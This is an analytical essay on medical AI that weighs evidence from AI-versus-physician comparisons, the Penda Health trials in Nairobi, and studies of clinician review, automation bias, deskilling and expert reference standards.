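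A patient history written in hospital can also reveal the diagnosis. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compared a newer system with MIRA-v2, the successor to the MIRA system in *Nature*, and excluded admissions where the history revealed the diagnosis.

The other *Nature* paper tested a version of AMIE, Google's research chatbot, that plans treatment over three outpatient visits. Its plans followed clinical guidelines more closely than those of 21 practising UK physicians. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports that AMIE also scored 58% on the harder questions in a new 600-question medication test, while the physicians scored 48% even though they could look things up.

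The comparison is fair because careful doctors look things up, and a ten-point lead is substantial, but the AI still got two in five hard questions about drugs wrong. Agreement with guidelines is a good measure for a patient with one common disease, but a weaker one for someone like Tomás, whose heart failure changed what his doctor should do about his cancer.

### Where AI did worse

AMIE's results were less impressive with real patients. Researchers from Google and Beth Israel gave it to people who had booked an urgent primary care appointment, and 98 of them chatted with it and then saw their doctor. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the study ran from April to November 2025 and appeared in *The Lancet*.

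The supervising doctors did not need to stop any of the 98 conversations, though they clarified something in five and noted one invented fact. This is encouraging, but if one conversation in 33 were dangerous enough to stop, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 98.

AMIE's first choice matched the patient's eventual diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its first seven choices included it in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. In the simulated consultations with a supervising physician, the correct diagnosis came first in 82%. The versions, cases and scoring differ, so the 26-point gap is not an exact measure of lost accuracy.

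Reviewers who did not know who wrote each plan rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. This is partly because the physicians could examine the patient and read the whole record, while AMIE could not, but an AI working alone from a chat would have the same disadvantage. One clinician thought AMIE had done slight harm by listing lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility, which may have frightened the patient. A list of seven possible diagnoses is useful to a doctor, who knows how unlikely the last few are.

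The study enrolled only English-speaking adults who were already patients of the practice, and it excluded those with known pregnancies or psychiatric complaints. Brodeur and colleagues' patients and the records in MIMIC-IV also came from Beth Israel. Four of the year's best-known results are therefore based on patients treated at one Boston hospital.

Averages can also hide particular failures. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that MIRA matched or beat doctors in many, but not all, of the conditions tested. MIRA's developers acknowledge that it sometimes departed from best practice. According to the JAMA article, physicians have also matched or beaten AI on cases with atypical features.

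Some failures come from the person using the AI. NDTV describes a large study in *Nature Medicine* in which AI models did well when researchers tested them alone, but members of the public who used the same models did not consistently make better medical decisions. Someone in pain at home may leave out important facts, and then has to decide how to act on the reply, including whether to go to hospital that night.

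This matters for the argument that AI should serve people who cannot get a doctor, because those people also have nobody to help them use it. The problem is smaller for retinopathy screening, where clinic staff operate the system.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Unlike the studies above, two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried to measure whether AI made patients healthier. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often have no senior doctor to consult.

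Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finished part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or prescriptions, the AI checked it in the background. A green light meant no concerns, and a yellow light meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could choose to read. A red light meant a possible safety problem, and the clinician had to read the warning before continuing but could then follow or ignore the advice.

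Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who checked notes from the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

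The patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain the gap.

The error figures help explain why. They imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of visits without AI. Since only about one in 25 patients failed to feel better, most of these errors cannot have made much difference by the time of the call, and preventing about an eighth of them could not have either. Some may still matter later, as when an unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance.

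The physicians also judged care from the clinicians' notes. A clinician who asked about an important symptom but did not record it could appear to have made an error, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to record such details. Over the study, the share of visits that first drew a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were improving their practice, but the clinicians may partly have been learning what to write in their notes to avoid a warning. Several of the study's authors worked for OpenAI or Penda, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

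### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a Gates Foundation-funded trial of AI Consult at Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They did not randomise individual patients, because clinicians would apply what they had learned from the AI to their next patients.

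The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Failure meant the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

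Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had AI (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%). Comparing these percentages is misleading because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, clinicians with AI saw 90 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 585. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the difference between the percentages partly reflects which clinics the patients attended.

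After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Failure was estimated to be less likely with AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but both ranges include no difference, so the trial does not establish that AI helped.

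### Why it could have missed a modest benefit

The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A reduction that large would be remarkable for a tool that only comments on a clinician's notes.

If the true benefit is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, two groups of about 4,650 patients each would have about 93 failures without AI and 70 with it, a difference of 23. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, which makes chance differences between the groups larger. With the allowance the researchers made for this when planning the trial, chance alone could produce a difference of about 30. A trial of this size would therefore detect the benefit only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 40,000 patients.

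Deaths and hospital stays are more important outcomes, but they are rare in primary care. Only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or were hospitalized. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could pass on what they had learned. Penda already audited its clinicians, so it had less room to improve than many clinics. Two weeks is too short to show the effect of better treatment for a chronic disease. GPT-4o was not the strongest model available even at the time. Penda had picked it partly because it answered fast enough for clinicians to use.

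The trial tested clinicians with AI advice, not AI alone, and the clinicians often did not take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red warning. They judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28%.

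This trial did not test an AI with the final say, although people on both sides of the argument about autonomy cite it. Such an AI might have prevented more failures, or its unsafe advice might have caused new ones that clinicians in the trial avoided.

### Better process and better health

The trial did find that experts who reviewed 2,000 of the notes were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji takes this as a warning about the whole case for autonomous AI.

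Researchers have long divided quality of care into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (such as making a diagnosis) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Ranji says decades of work on improving care have shown that doing better on a measurable process does not necessarily help patients. Some processes are strongly linked to health, but hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. Most studies that show AI beating doctors measure processes. Ranji concludes that researchers should compare AI and clinicians on outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harms before AI replaces clinicians.

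Ranji goes too far when he writes that AI did not affect treatment failure in Kenya, since the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. But other results from the trial support him. Treatment of high blood pressure, which has a well-established benefit, did not improve. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed and started treatment in 17% of those diagnosed, compared with 5.5% and 24% for clinicians without AI. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither favours AI. Correct use of antibiotics did not improve either. Experts did rate the notes more highly when clinicians had AI, but the tool let clinicians copy its suggestions into them.

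One reply to Ranji is that doctors rarely have to meet this standard. Medical schools and licensing boards rely on exams and supervised practice, and nobody runs a randomised trial to find out whether a new doctor's patients live longer. Requiring such a trial for every AI tool could keep useful tools from patients for years.

This reply works well where the link between process and outcome is already strong. An AI that adjusts insulin and brings blood sugar into range does not need to prove again that controlling blood sugar is worthwhile. The reply is less convincing for a general diagnostic AI. A doctor who does well in an exam has also spent years examining patients under supervision, so the mark is evidence of abilities that the exam does not test. A language model has not had that training, so the same mark is not evidence that it has those abilities. A model's mistakes can also recur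 in every clinic that uses it, while a poor doctor harms only their own patients.

Wide use also makes large trials easier to run. Penda alone records more than 1,000 visits a day, so a trial with 40,000 patients would be difficult but plausible.

### The comparisons side by side

Only the trial in the last row both randomised clinicians and measured what happened to patients.

| Task | Comparator | Result | Type of evidence |
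|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on arrival in an emergency department (o1-preview) | Two experienced physicians | Correct or close: AI 67%, physicians 50% and 55% | Real records of 76 patients, with no effect on their care |
| Working up difficult published cases (MAI-DxO) | Generalists working alone with reference materials | AI 83%, physicians 36% | Simulation |
| Working up emergency cases (MAI-DxO) | Generalists working alone with reference materials | AI 80%, physicians 47% | Simulation based on 325 hospital records |
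| Diagnosing emergency patients (MIRA) | A small panel of physicians | AI about 87%, physicians 78% | Simulation based on more than 500 hospital records |
| Answering harder medication questions (AMIE) | Primary care physicians who could look things up | AI 58%, physicians 48% | Written test |
| Planning care before an appointment (AMIE) | Primary care physicians | Physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective | 98 real patients, with a doctor watching |
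| Medical decisions by members of the public using AI | The same AI models tested alone | The models did well alone, but their users did not consistently decide better | Study of public users |
| Primary care with AI advice (Korom and colleagues) | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Physicians' ratings of notes from real visits |
| Primary care with AI advice (Agweyu and colleagues) | Clinical officers without the tool | Treatment failure 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds 23% lower with AI, possibly by chance | Randomised trial measuring patient outcomes |

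## Whether a clinician's review improves the AI's decisions

Most of these comparisons scored the AI and the clinicians separately. In a hospital where a clinician reviews the AI's output, the final decision is that output as the clinician accepted or changed it. Whether this is better than using the AI alone depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician corrects its errors, and how often the clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one.

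### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a clinician corrects 30% of the AI's errors and makes 5% of its correct outputs wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she fixes 3 errors in every 100 cases and introduces 4.5, so her review makes the decisions worse. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, she fixes 6 and introduces 4 at the same rates, so her review improves them.

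The table shows how careful a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors has to be as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Errors she fixes in 10,000 cases | Share of correct outputs she can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 7.5% (1 in 13) |
| 10% | 300 | 3.3% (1 in 30) |
| 5% | 150 | 1.6% (1 in 63) |
| 1% | 30 | 0.3% (1 in 330) |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.03% (1 in 3,330) |

Equivalently, review reduces errors if more than half of the clinician's overrides are right, leaving aside cases where she replaces one wrong answer with another. In the first example, 3 of her 7.5 overrides are right, and in the second, 6 of 10 are. A hospital that later learns the correct answers could therefore tell whether review helps by checking only the cases where clinicians changed the AI's output.

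Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the example with a 10% error rate, review still does more good than harm if the average mistake she fixes is over 1.5 times as bad as the average mistake she adds. If she catches 3 cancers the AI missed but adds 4.5 unnecessary biopsies, most people would want her to keep reviewing. But if the 6 mistakes she fixes in the second example are false alarms and the 4 she adds are missed cancers, her review does more harm than good even though it lowers the number of errors.

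### People using AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the 106 experiments that the JAMA article relies on. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

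That average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but when the people were better, the combination beat either alone by 0.46. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the experiments mostly tested whether people could tell good advice from bad.

One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with using the AI alone, leaving the final decision to people added 4 errors per 100 hotel reviews but removed 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

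These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many of the participants were students or online workers, not doctors. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.35, much as in the earlier analysis.

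The second figure is less reliable than the first. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had tested the AI alone, and the researchers hand-checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also favours whichever side did better by chance, so the true shortfall is probably a little smaller. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any one hospital.

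*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies that recorded each clinician's judgement with and without AI, along with the AI's own answer. The studies covered six clinical settings and 8,723 judgements. In all six settings, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Some clinicians saw the same case twice, which may have affected their second answer.

This helps explain why reviews of the field can be so positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that most of 140 studies reported benefits from combining people and AI. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes meta-analyses from the same year in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone, although publication bias may have inflated the benefit. These results are a good reason to give an AI to a clinician who would otherwise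 work without one, but they cannot justify requiring a clinician to review an AI that could work without her. Whether that requirement is justified depends on how well the AI does alone.

### Doctors using language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the choice of next tests, without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

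The doctors never saw the answers that scored 92%, so the trial does not show that they made those answers worse. Each doctor wrote their own questions to the chatbot, and about a third had used one at most once before, while the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. The 92% also comes from only three attempts at six cases. The trial is good evidence that access to a chatbot does not by itself make doctors much better at diagnosis. It cannot be used to estimate d or f, because the doctors were not given a finished answer to review.

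A second trial by Goh and others, published in 2025, tested decisions about patients' care instead of diagnosis. This time, according to Bokov and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who did not, though they took longer. The physicians who used GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

In the randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians assisted by a newer model, GPT-5.4, still scored below the leading models working alone. In the chat records, the AI often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians then left out of their answers. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's recommendations in those chats would have scored alone. So the physicians had useful ideas that the AI lacked, but they lost more by leaving out the AI's ideas than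 they gained by adding their own.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, found the same pattern in a much larger study of treatment planning. A panel of 20 senior doctors first wrote down what an acceptable plan had to cover in each of 40 difficult lung cancer cases. Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions wrote plans. Plans written without help scored an average of 53 out of 100, those written with a search tool 61, and those written with an AI system that used the same knowledge base as the search tool 66. The AI's own plans were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those the physicians wrote with its help.

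Part of that gap may reflect what physicians chose to write down. A surgeon who would obviously check a patient's lung function before operating might not mention it, and would lose points. Several authors also work for the technology company Medlinker. But omission is a real problem for review, because a clinician can make a good plan worse without disagreeing with any of it. If she reads ten sensible recommendations and writes up only the seven she remembers, the other three are dropped without being recorded as overrides.

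Some combinations of people and AI have outperformed either alone. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from analytica-world, reports on a study in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did best because the people and the AI made different mistakes. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and others in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases. The study of collectives used written cases and covered only diagnosis. Pooling many opinions also differs from review, in which a single clinician has to decide which of the AI's answers to reject.

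### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh and colleagues' six cases to test a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to work with doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors either to see the AI's assessment of a case before giving their own or to give their own first. After the doctor and the AI had each assessed the case, the AI listed their points of agreement and disagreement and critiqued each diagnosis.

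| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing any AI output | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's assessment | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups of doctors improved on the unaided score, and the order made no clear difference to the overall result. However, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for a patient. Their overall score was close enough to the AI's that chance could explain the gap. This is a better result for review than Goh and colleagues', since the doctors did not make the AI's answers much worse. But the score for AI alone comes from 30 answers to six cases, too few to detect a small loss or gain from review.

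For the doctors who answered first, the AI's advice raised scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered them in 12 and left them unchanged in 83. This reverses the usual roles, since the AI reviewed the doctor's answer.

The AI might have done even better if it had assessed the cases independently. In a sample of cases where it saw the doctor's answers first, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered without seeing them. The doctor's answers influenced the AI even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them. A second opinion that repeats the first is less likely to catch its mistakes. Software could avoid this by having the AI finish its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

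Unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials, so Everett and colleagues attribute the larger benefit from AI in their trial to their design. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with language models than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, and nobody randomised doctors between the two designs.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Unlike these trials, one in Pakistan tested how doctors respond to advice that the researchers knew was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of looking at GPT-4o's recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half were offered sound recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with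 deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received sound advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90% and 76% of cases, respectively. After adjustment, the difference in first-choice accuracy was 18 percentage points (confidence interval 10 to 27).

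That average includes three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right about 54% to 62% of the time on the three cases with errors. Avoiding the AI's mistakes that often would be a high value of d. But some physicians avoided them only because they had not looked at the AI's advice. The AI was also wrong in half their cases, and doctors might check an AI less carefully if it were wrong only once in a hundred cases.

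The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much harm the bad advice did on its own. The physicians with flawed advice received three bad recommendations and also lost the benefit of three good ones, and the 18 points combine both effects. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and others that comes closer to measuring the harm. In that study, advice from a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

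### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes a reviewer catch fewer of the AI's errors. Algorithm aversion makes her reject more of its correct outputs and replace them with her own mistakes.

Researchers have found both problems among doctors. The Pakistani trial is evidence of automation bias. As evidence of algorithm aversion, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which people discounted the AI's advice when it was right. In the Kenyan trial, too, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts judged nearly all of those warnings sound.

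These two faults are linked, because telling a reviewer to be more sceptical of the AI usually raises both d and f, and telling her to trust it more usually lowers both. A reviewer who accepts every AI decision has a d and an f of zero, so patients get exactly the AI's results, while one who ignores the AI gives them exactly her own.

Whether a reviewer's scepticism helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a trusting reviewer corrects 20% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, while a sceptical one corrects 50% and wrongly changes 8%.

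| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reviewer | 1.1 fewer errors per 100 cases | 3.2 fewer |
| Sceptical reviewer | 2.2 more errors per 100 cases | 3.6 fewer |

With the weaker AI, the sceptical reviewer does slightly better than the trusting one. With the stronger AI, the sceptical reviewer makes the AI's decisions worse, while the trusting reviewer improves them despite accepting four out of five of the AI's mistakes. An audit of only the AI's mistakes would make the sceptical reviewer look much better. A hospital that warns its staff about automation bias should therefore count the correct outputs they wrongly change as well as the errors they miss.

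Getting better at telling which outputs are wrong is the only change in the reviewer that always helps, because it raises d without raising f. A reviewer can do this if she has information the AI lacks or understands where it tends to fail.

### When the doctor and the AI know the same things

Even a doctor with no bias for or against AI can make worse decisions after hearing its advice. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, the effect of advice is the value of the information it adds to the doctor's own, minus the loss from combining the two badly. A doctor who combined them perfectly would never do worse with advice, because she could always ignore it, but a real doctor does worse whenever the loss is larger than the value of the added information.

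In the model, that loss comes from the double counting described earlier. Suppose a disease affects one patient in a hundred, and a doctor should treat it only if the patient probably has it. She finds that a patient has a sign that is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The sign raises the probability that the patient has the disease from 1% to about 17%, so she should not treat.

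Now an AI reports a finding of the same strength. If the finding comes from a blood test she has not seen, and is independent of her examination, the probability rises to about 80% and she should treat. Neither she nor the AI would have reached that conclusion alone. But if the AI got the finding from her own examination notes, it adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 17%. If she counts it as new evidence anyway, she will believe the probability is 80% and treat someone who probably does not have the disease.

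Amin and colleagues use "overlap" to mean the share of the AI's information that the doctor already has. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse, a better AI and the doctor do best together, and a very good AI does best alone. They argue that the overlap stays roughly the same as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. A newer model trained to read the same notes may therefore be more accurate, but doctors could just as easily count the same evidence twice. Software that showed which facts the AI had used could help doctors tell whether its opinion was new evidence.

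### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most obvious remedy is to explain the AI's reasoning, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but this result compares separate experiments that also differed in other ways. It also measures the gain over people working alone, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people improve on the AI.

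Clinical studies of explanations are less encouraging. In the study by Jabbour and others, visual explanations did not remove the harm done by the biased AI. Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and others in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing has the same effect as extra trust, because clinicians reject fewer of the AI's wrong answers as well as fewer of its right ones. Explanations help reviewers only if they are noticeably worse when the AI is wrong, but language models can explain a wrong diagnosis fluently.

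Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis either. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, outlines a trial of a more elaborate version, in which doctors get a reminder of the AI's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This should help if the AI's confidence is low for most of its mistakes. But a high-confidence mistake would get a reassuring colour, and a doctor who had learned to rely on the colours might be less likely to catch it than without them.

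Requiring doctors to give an opinion before they see the AI's is meant to keep the AI's answer from shaping theirs. In Everett and colleagues' trial, this brought no overall improvement, and the doctors who answered first did worse on diagnosis and next steps. But the main reason for the requirement is to protect patients when the AI is wrong, and the researchers did not plant any errors in its advice. A fair test would give flawed advice both to doctors who had already answered and to doctors who had not.

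Physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the advice was flawed, despite 20 hours of training on language models. Every participant had the training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it. General training about AI may not help a doctor recognize which particular answers are wrong. Doctors might learn more from feedback on their own past overrides, if the hospital can find out which of them were right.

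Giving people and AI different parts of a task has somewhat better support. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work this way performed better relative to the stronger partner. The researchers warn that this, too, is a pattern across experiments and does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The omissions in *First, do NOHARM* suggest a smaller change: having the physician accept or reject each of the AI's recommendations, which would at least mean that advice is rejected deliberately rather than forgotten.

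### Whether reviewers keep the skill they need

If relying on AI weakens a reviewer's own skill, she will correct a smaller share of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and she corrects 30% of its errors but changes 2% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. In 100 cases, she fixes an average of 3 errors and introduces 1.8. If lack of practice halves the share of errors she corrects, she fixes 1.5 and still introduces 1.8, so her review now increases the total number of errors even though the AI has not changed.

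The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors whose centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

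A six-point drop would matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed. Critics pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier.

Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of procedures. They may have kept the skill but become used to waiting for the software to point something out, and so paid less attention when it was off. Either cause could lead a doctor to miss an adenoma, but the remedies would differ. A habit of inattention might disappear after a few days without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining.

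Skills that doctors never acquire are harder to study, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. An experiment in schools gives some idea of the risk. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice problems, and gave some of the students access to GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but on an exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Trainee doctors are older and more motivated, and they learn from patients as well as from exercises, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But the result suggests that doing well with AI help is weak evidence that a trainee could catch the AI's mistakes.

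Research on human-AI teams mostly measures immediate performance, so it provides little evidence about how working with AI affects clinicians' skills over time. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish how it affects learning or the retention of skills, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most clinical studies used short-term measures of single tasks. A trial could find that review helps when the reviewers are doctors who trained without AI, but that result might not hold ten years later for doctors who trained with it. To find out, a hospital would have to test its reviewers regularly on cases where the AI's output is hidden and on cases where it is known to be wrong.

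## Who is right when the AI and the experts disagree

A hospital can count a reviewer's good and bad overrides only if it knows which answers were right. For many conditions, its only standard is the opinion of other doctors. Even if an AI detects more than those doctors do, the hospital will score it as wrong whenever it disagrees with them.

Suppose an expert panel makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. If AIs are graded on how often they agree with the panel, one that was right about all 100 patients would score 90%, while one that copied the panel, mistakes included, would score 100%, and a hospital that chose the higher score would buy the worse system.

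Benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) commonly score medical AI against doctors' judgments. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists nine recent ones, and at least six of them compare the AI's answers with doctors' reports, ratings or criteria.

### What an expert panel can settle

Experts also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them, and discarding the votes of seven outliers barely changed that figure. Physicians disagreed more often when a question was ambiguous or left out context, but no more often when the medicine was uncertain. A panel might therefore agree more if it had the missing facts, though ambiguity and missing context explained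 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Gitau points out that when haematologists vote on whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, the final label doesn't show that they disagreed. A myeloma diagnosis normally requires plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow, so a few borderline cells can decide it. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a professional convention. That seems right about what to call the cell, but the convention doesn't determine whether the patient will get worse without treatment, and an AI could predict that better than the doctors who supplied the labels.

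The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) accepts an expert panel's criteria as a reference standard if the panel sets them independently of the new test's results. If no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, it recommends reporting how often the new test agrees with the existing method, without calling this sensitivity or specificity. In part of their lung cancer study, Wang and colleagues similarly compared two physicians' judgements with those of a group of AI models and treated neither side as the standard.

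Other standards can show that the experts were wrong, but each has its own gaps.

| Standard | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Whether the AI follows current professional judgement | Whether the AI is right when it departs from that judgement |
| Biopsy or other test | Whether the people tested had the disease | Whether untested people had it, or whether it would ever have harmed them |
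| Later outcome | Whether the patient became ill or died | Whether a different decision would have prevented it |
| Benefit from treatment | Whether acting on the AI's answer helps patients on average | Which individual patients it helped |

Even a biopsy involves opinion, because a pathologist has to read it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached only 75% agreement overall, and 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

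### Cancers that nobody looked for

Biopsies also provide no information about people who never have one. In an invented example, doctors flag 50 people for possible cancer. All 50 have a biopsy, and 30 have cancer. An AI flags 60 people, including 40 of the doctors' 50, and 27 of those 40 have cancer. The doctors cleared the other 20, so nobody biopsies them.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 60 |
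| Cancers found among people who had a biopsy | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Sensitivity on those people | 100% | 90% |
| Cancers found if 8 of the other 20 have cancer | 30 of 38 | 35 of 38 |
| Sensitivity in that case | 79% | 92% |

The doctors score 100% on the biopsied patients because anyone they wrongly clear never has the biopsy that would reveal the mistake. The last two rows assume that nobody outside the flagged groups has cancer. Cancers that the doctors and the AI both missed would lower both sensitivities without changing which was higher. The AI has the higher sensitivity if more than three of the 20 have cancer, but the biopsies that doctors ordered cannot show whether they do.

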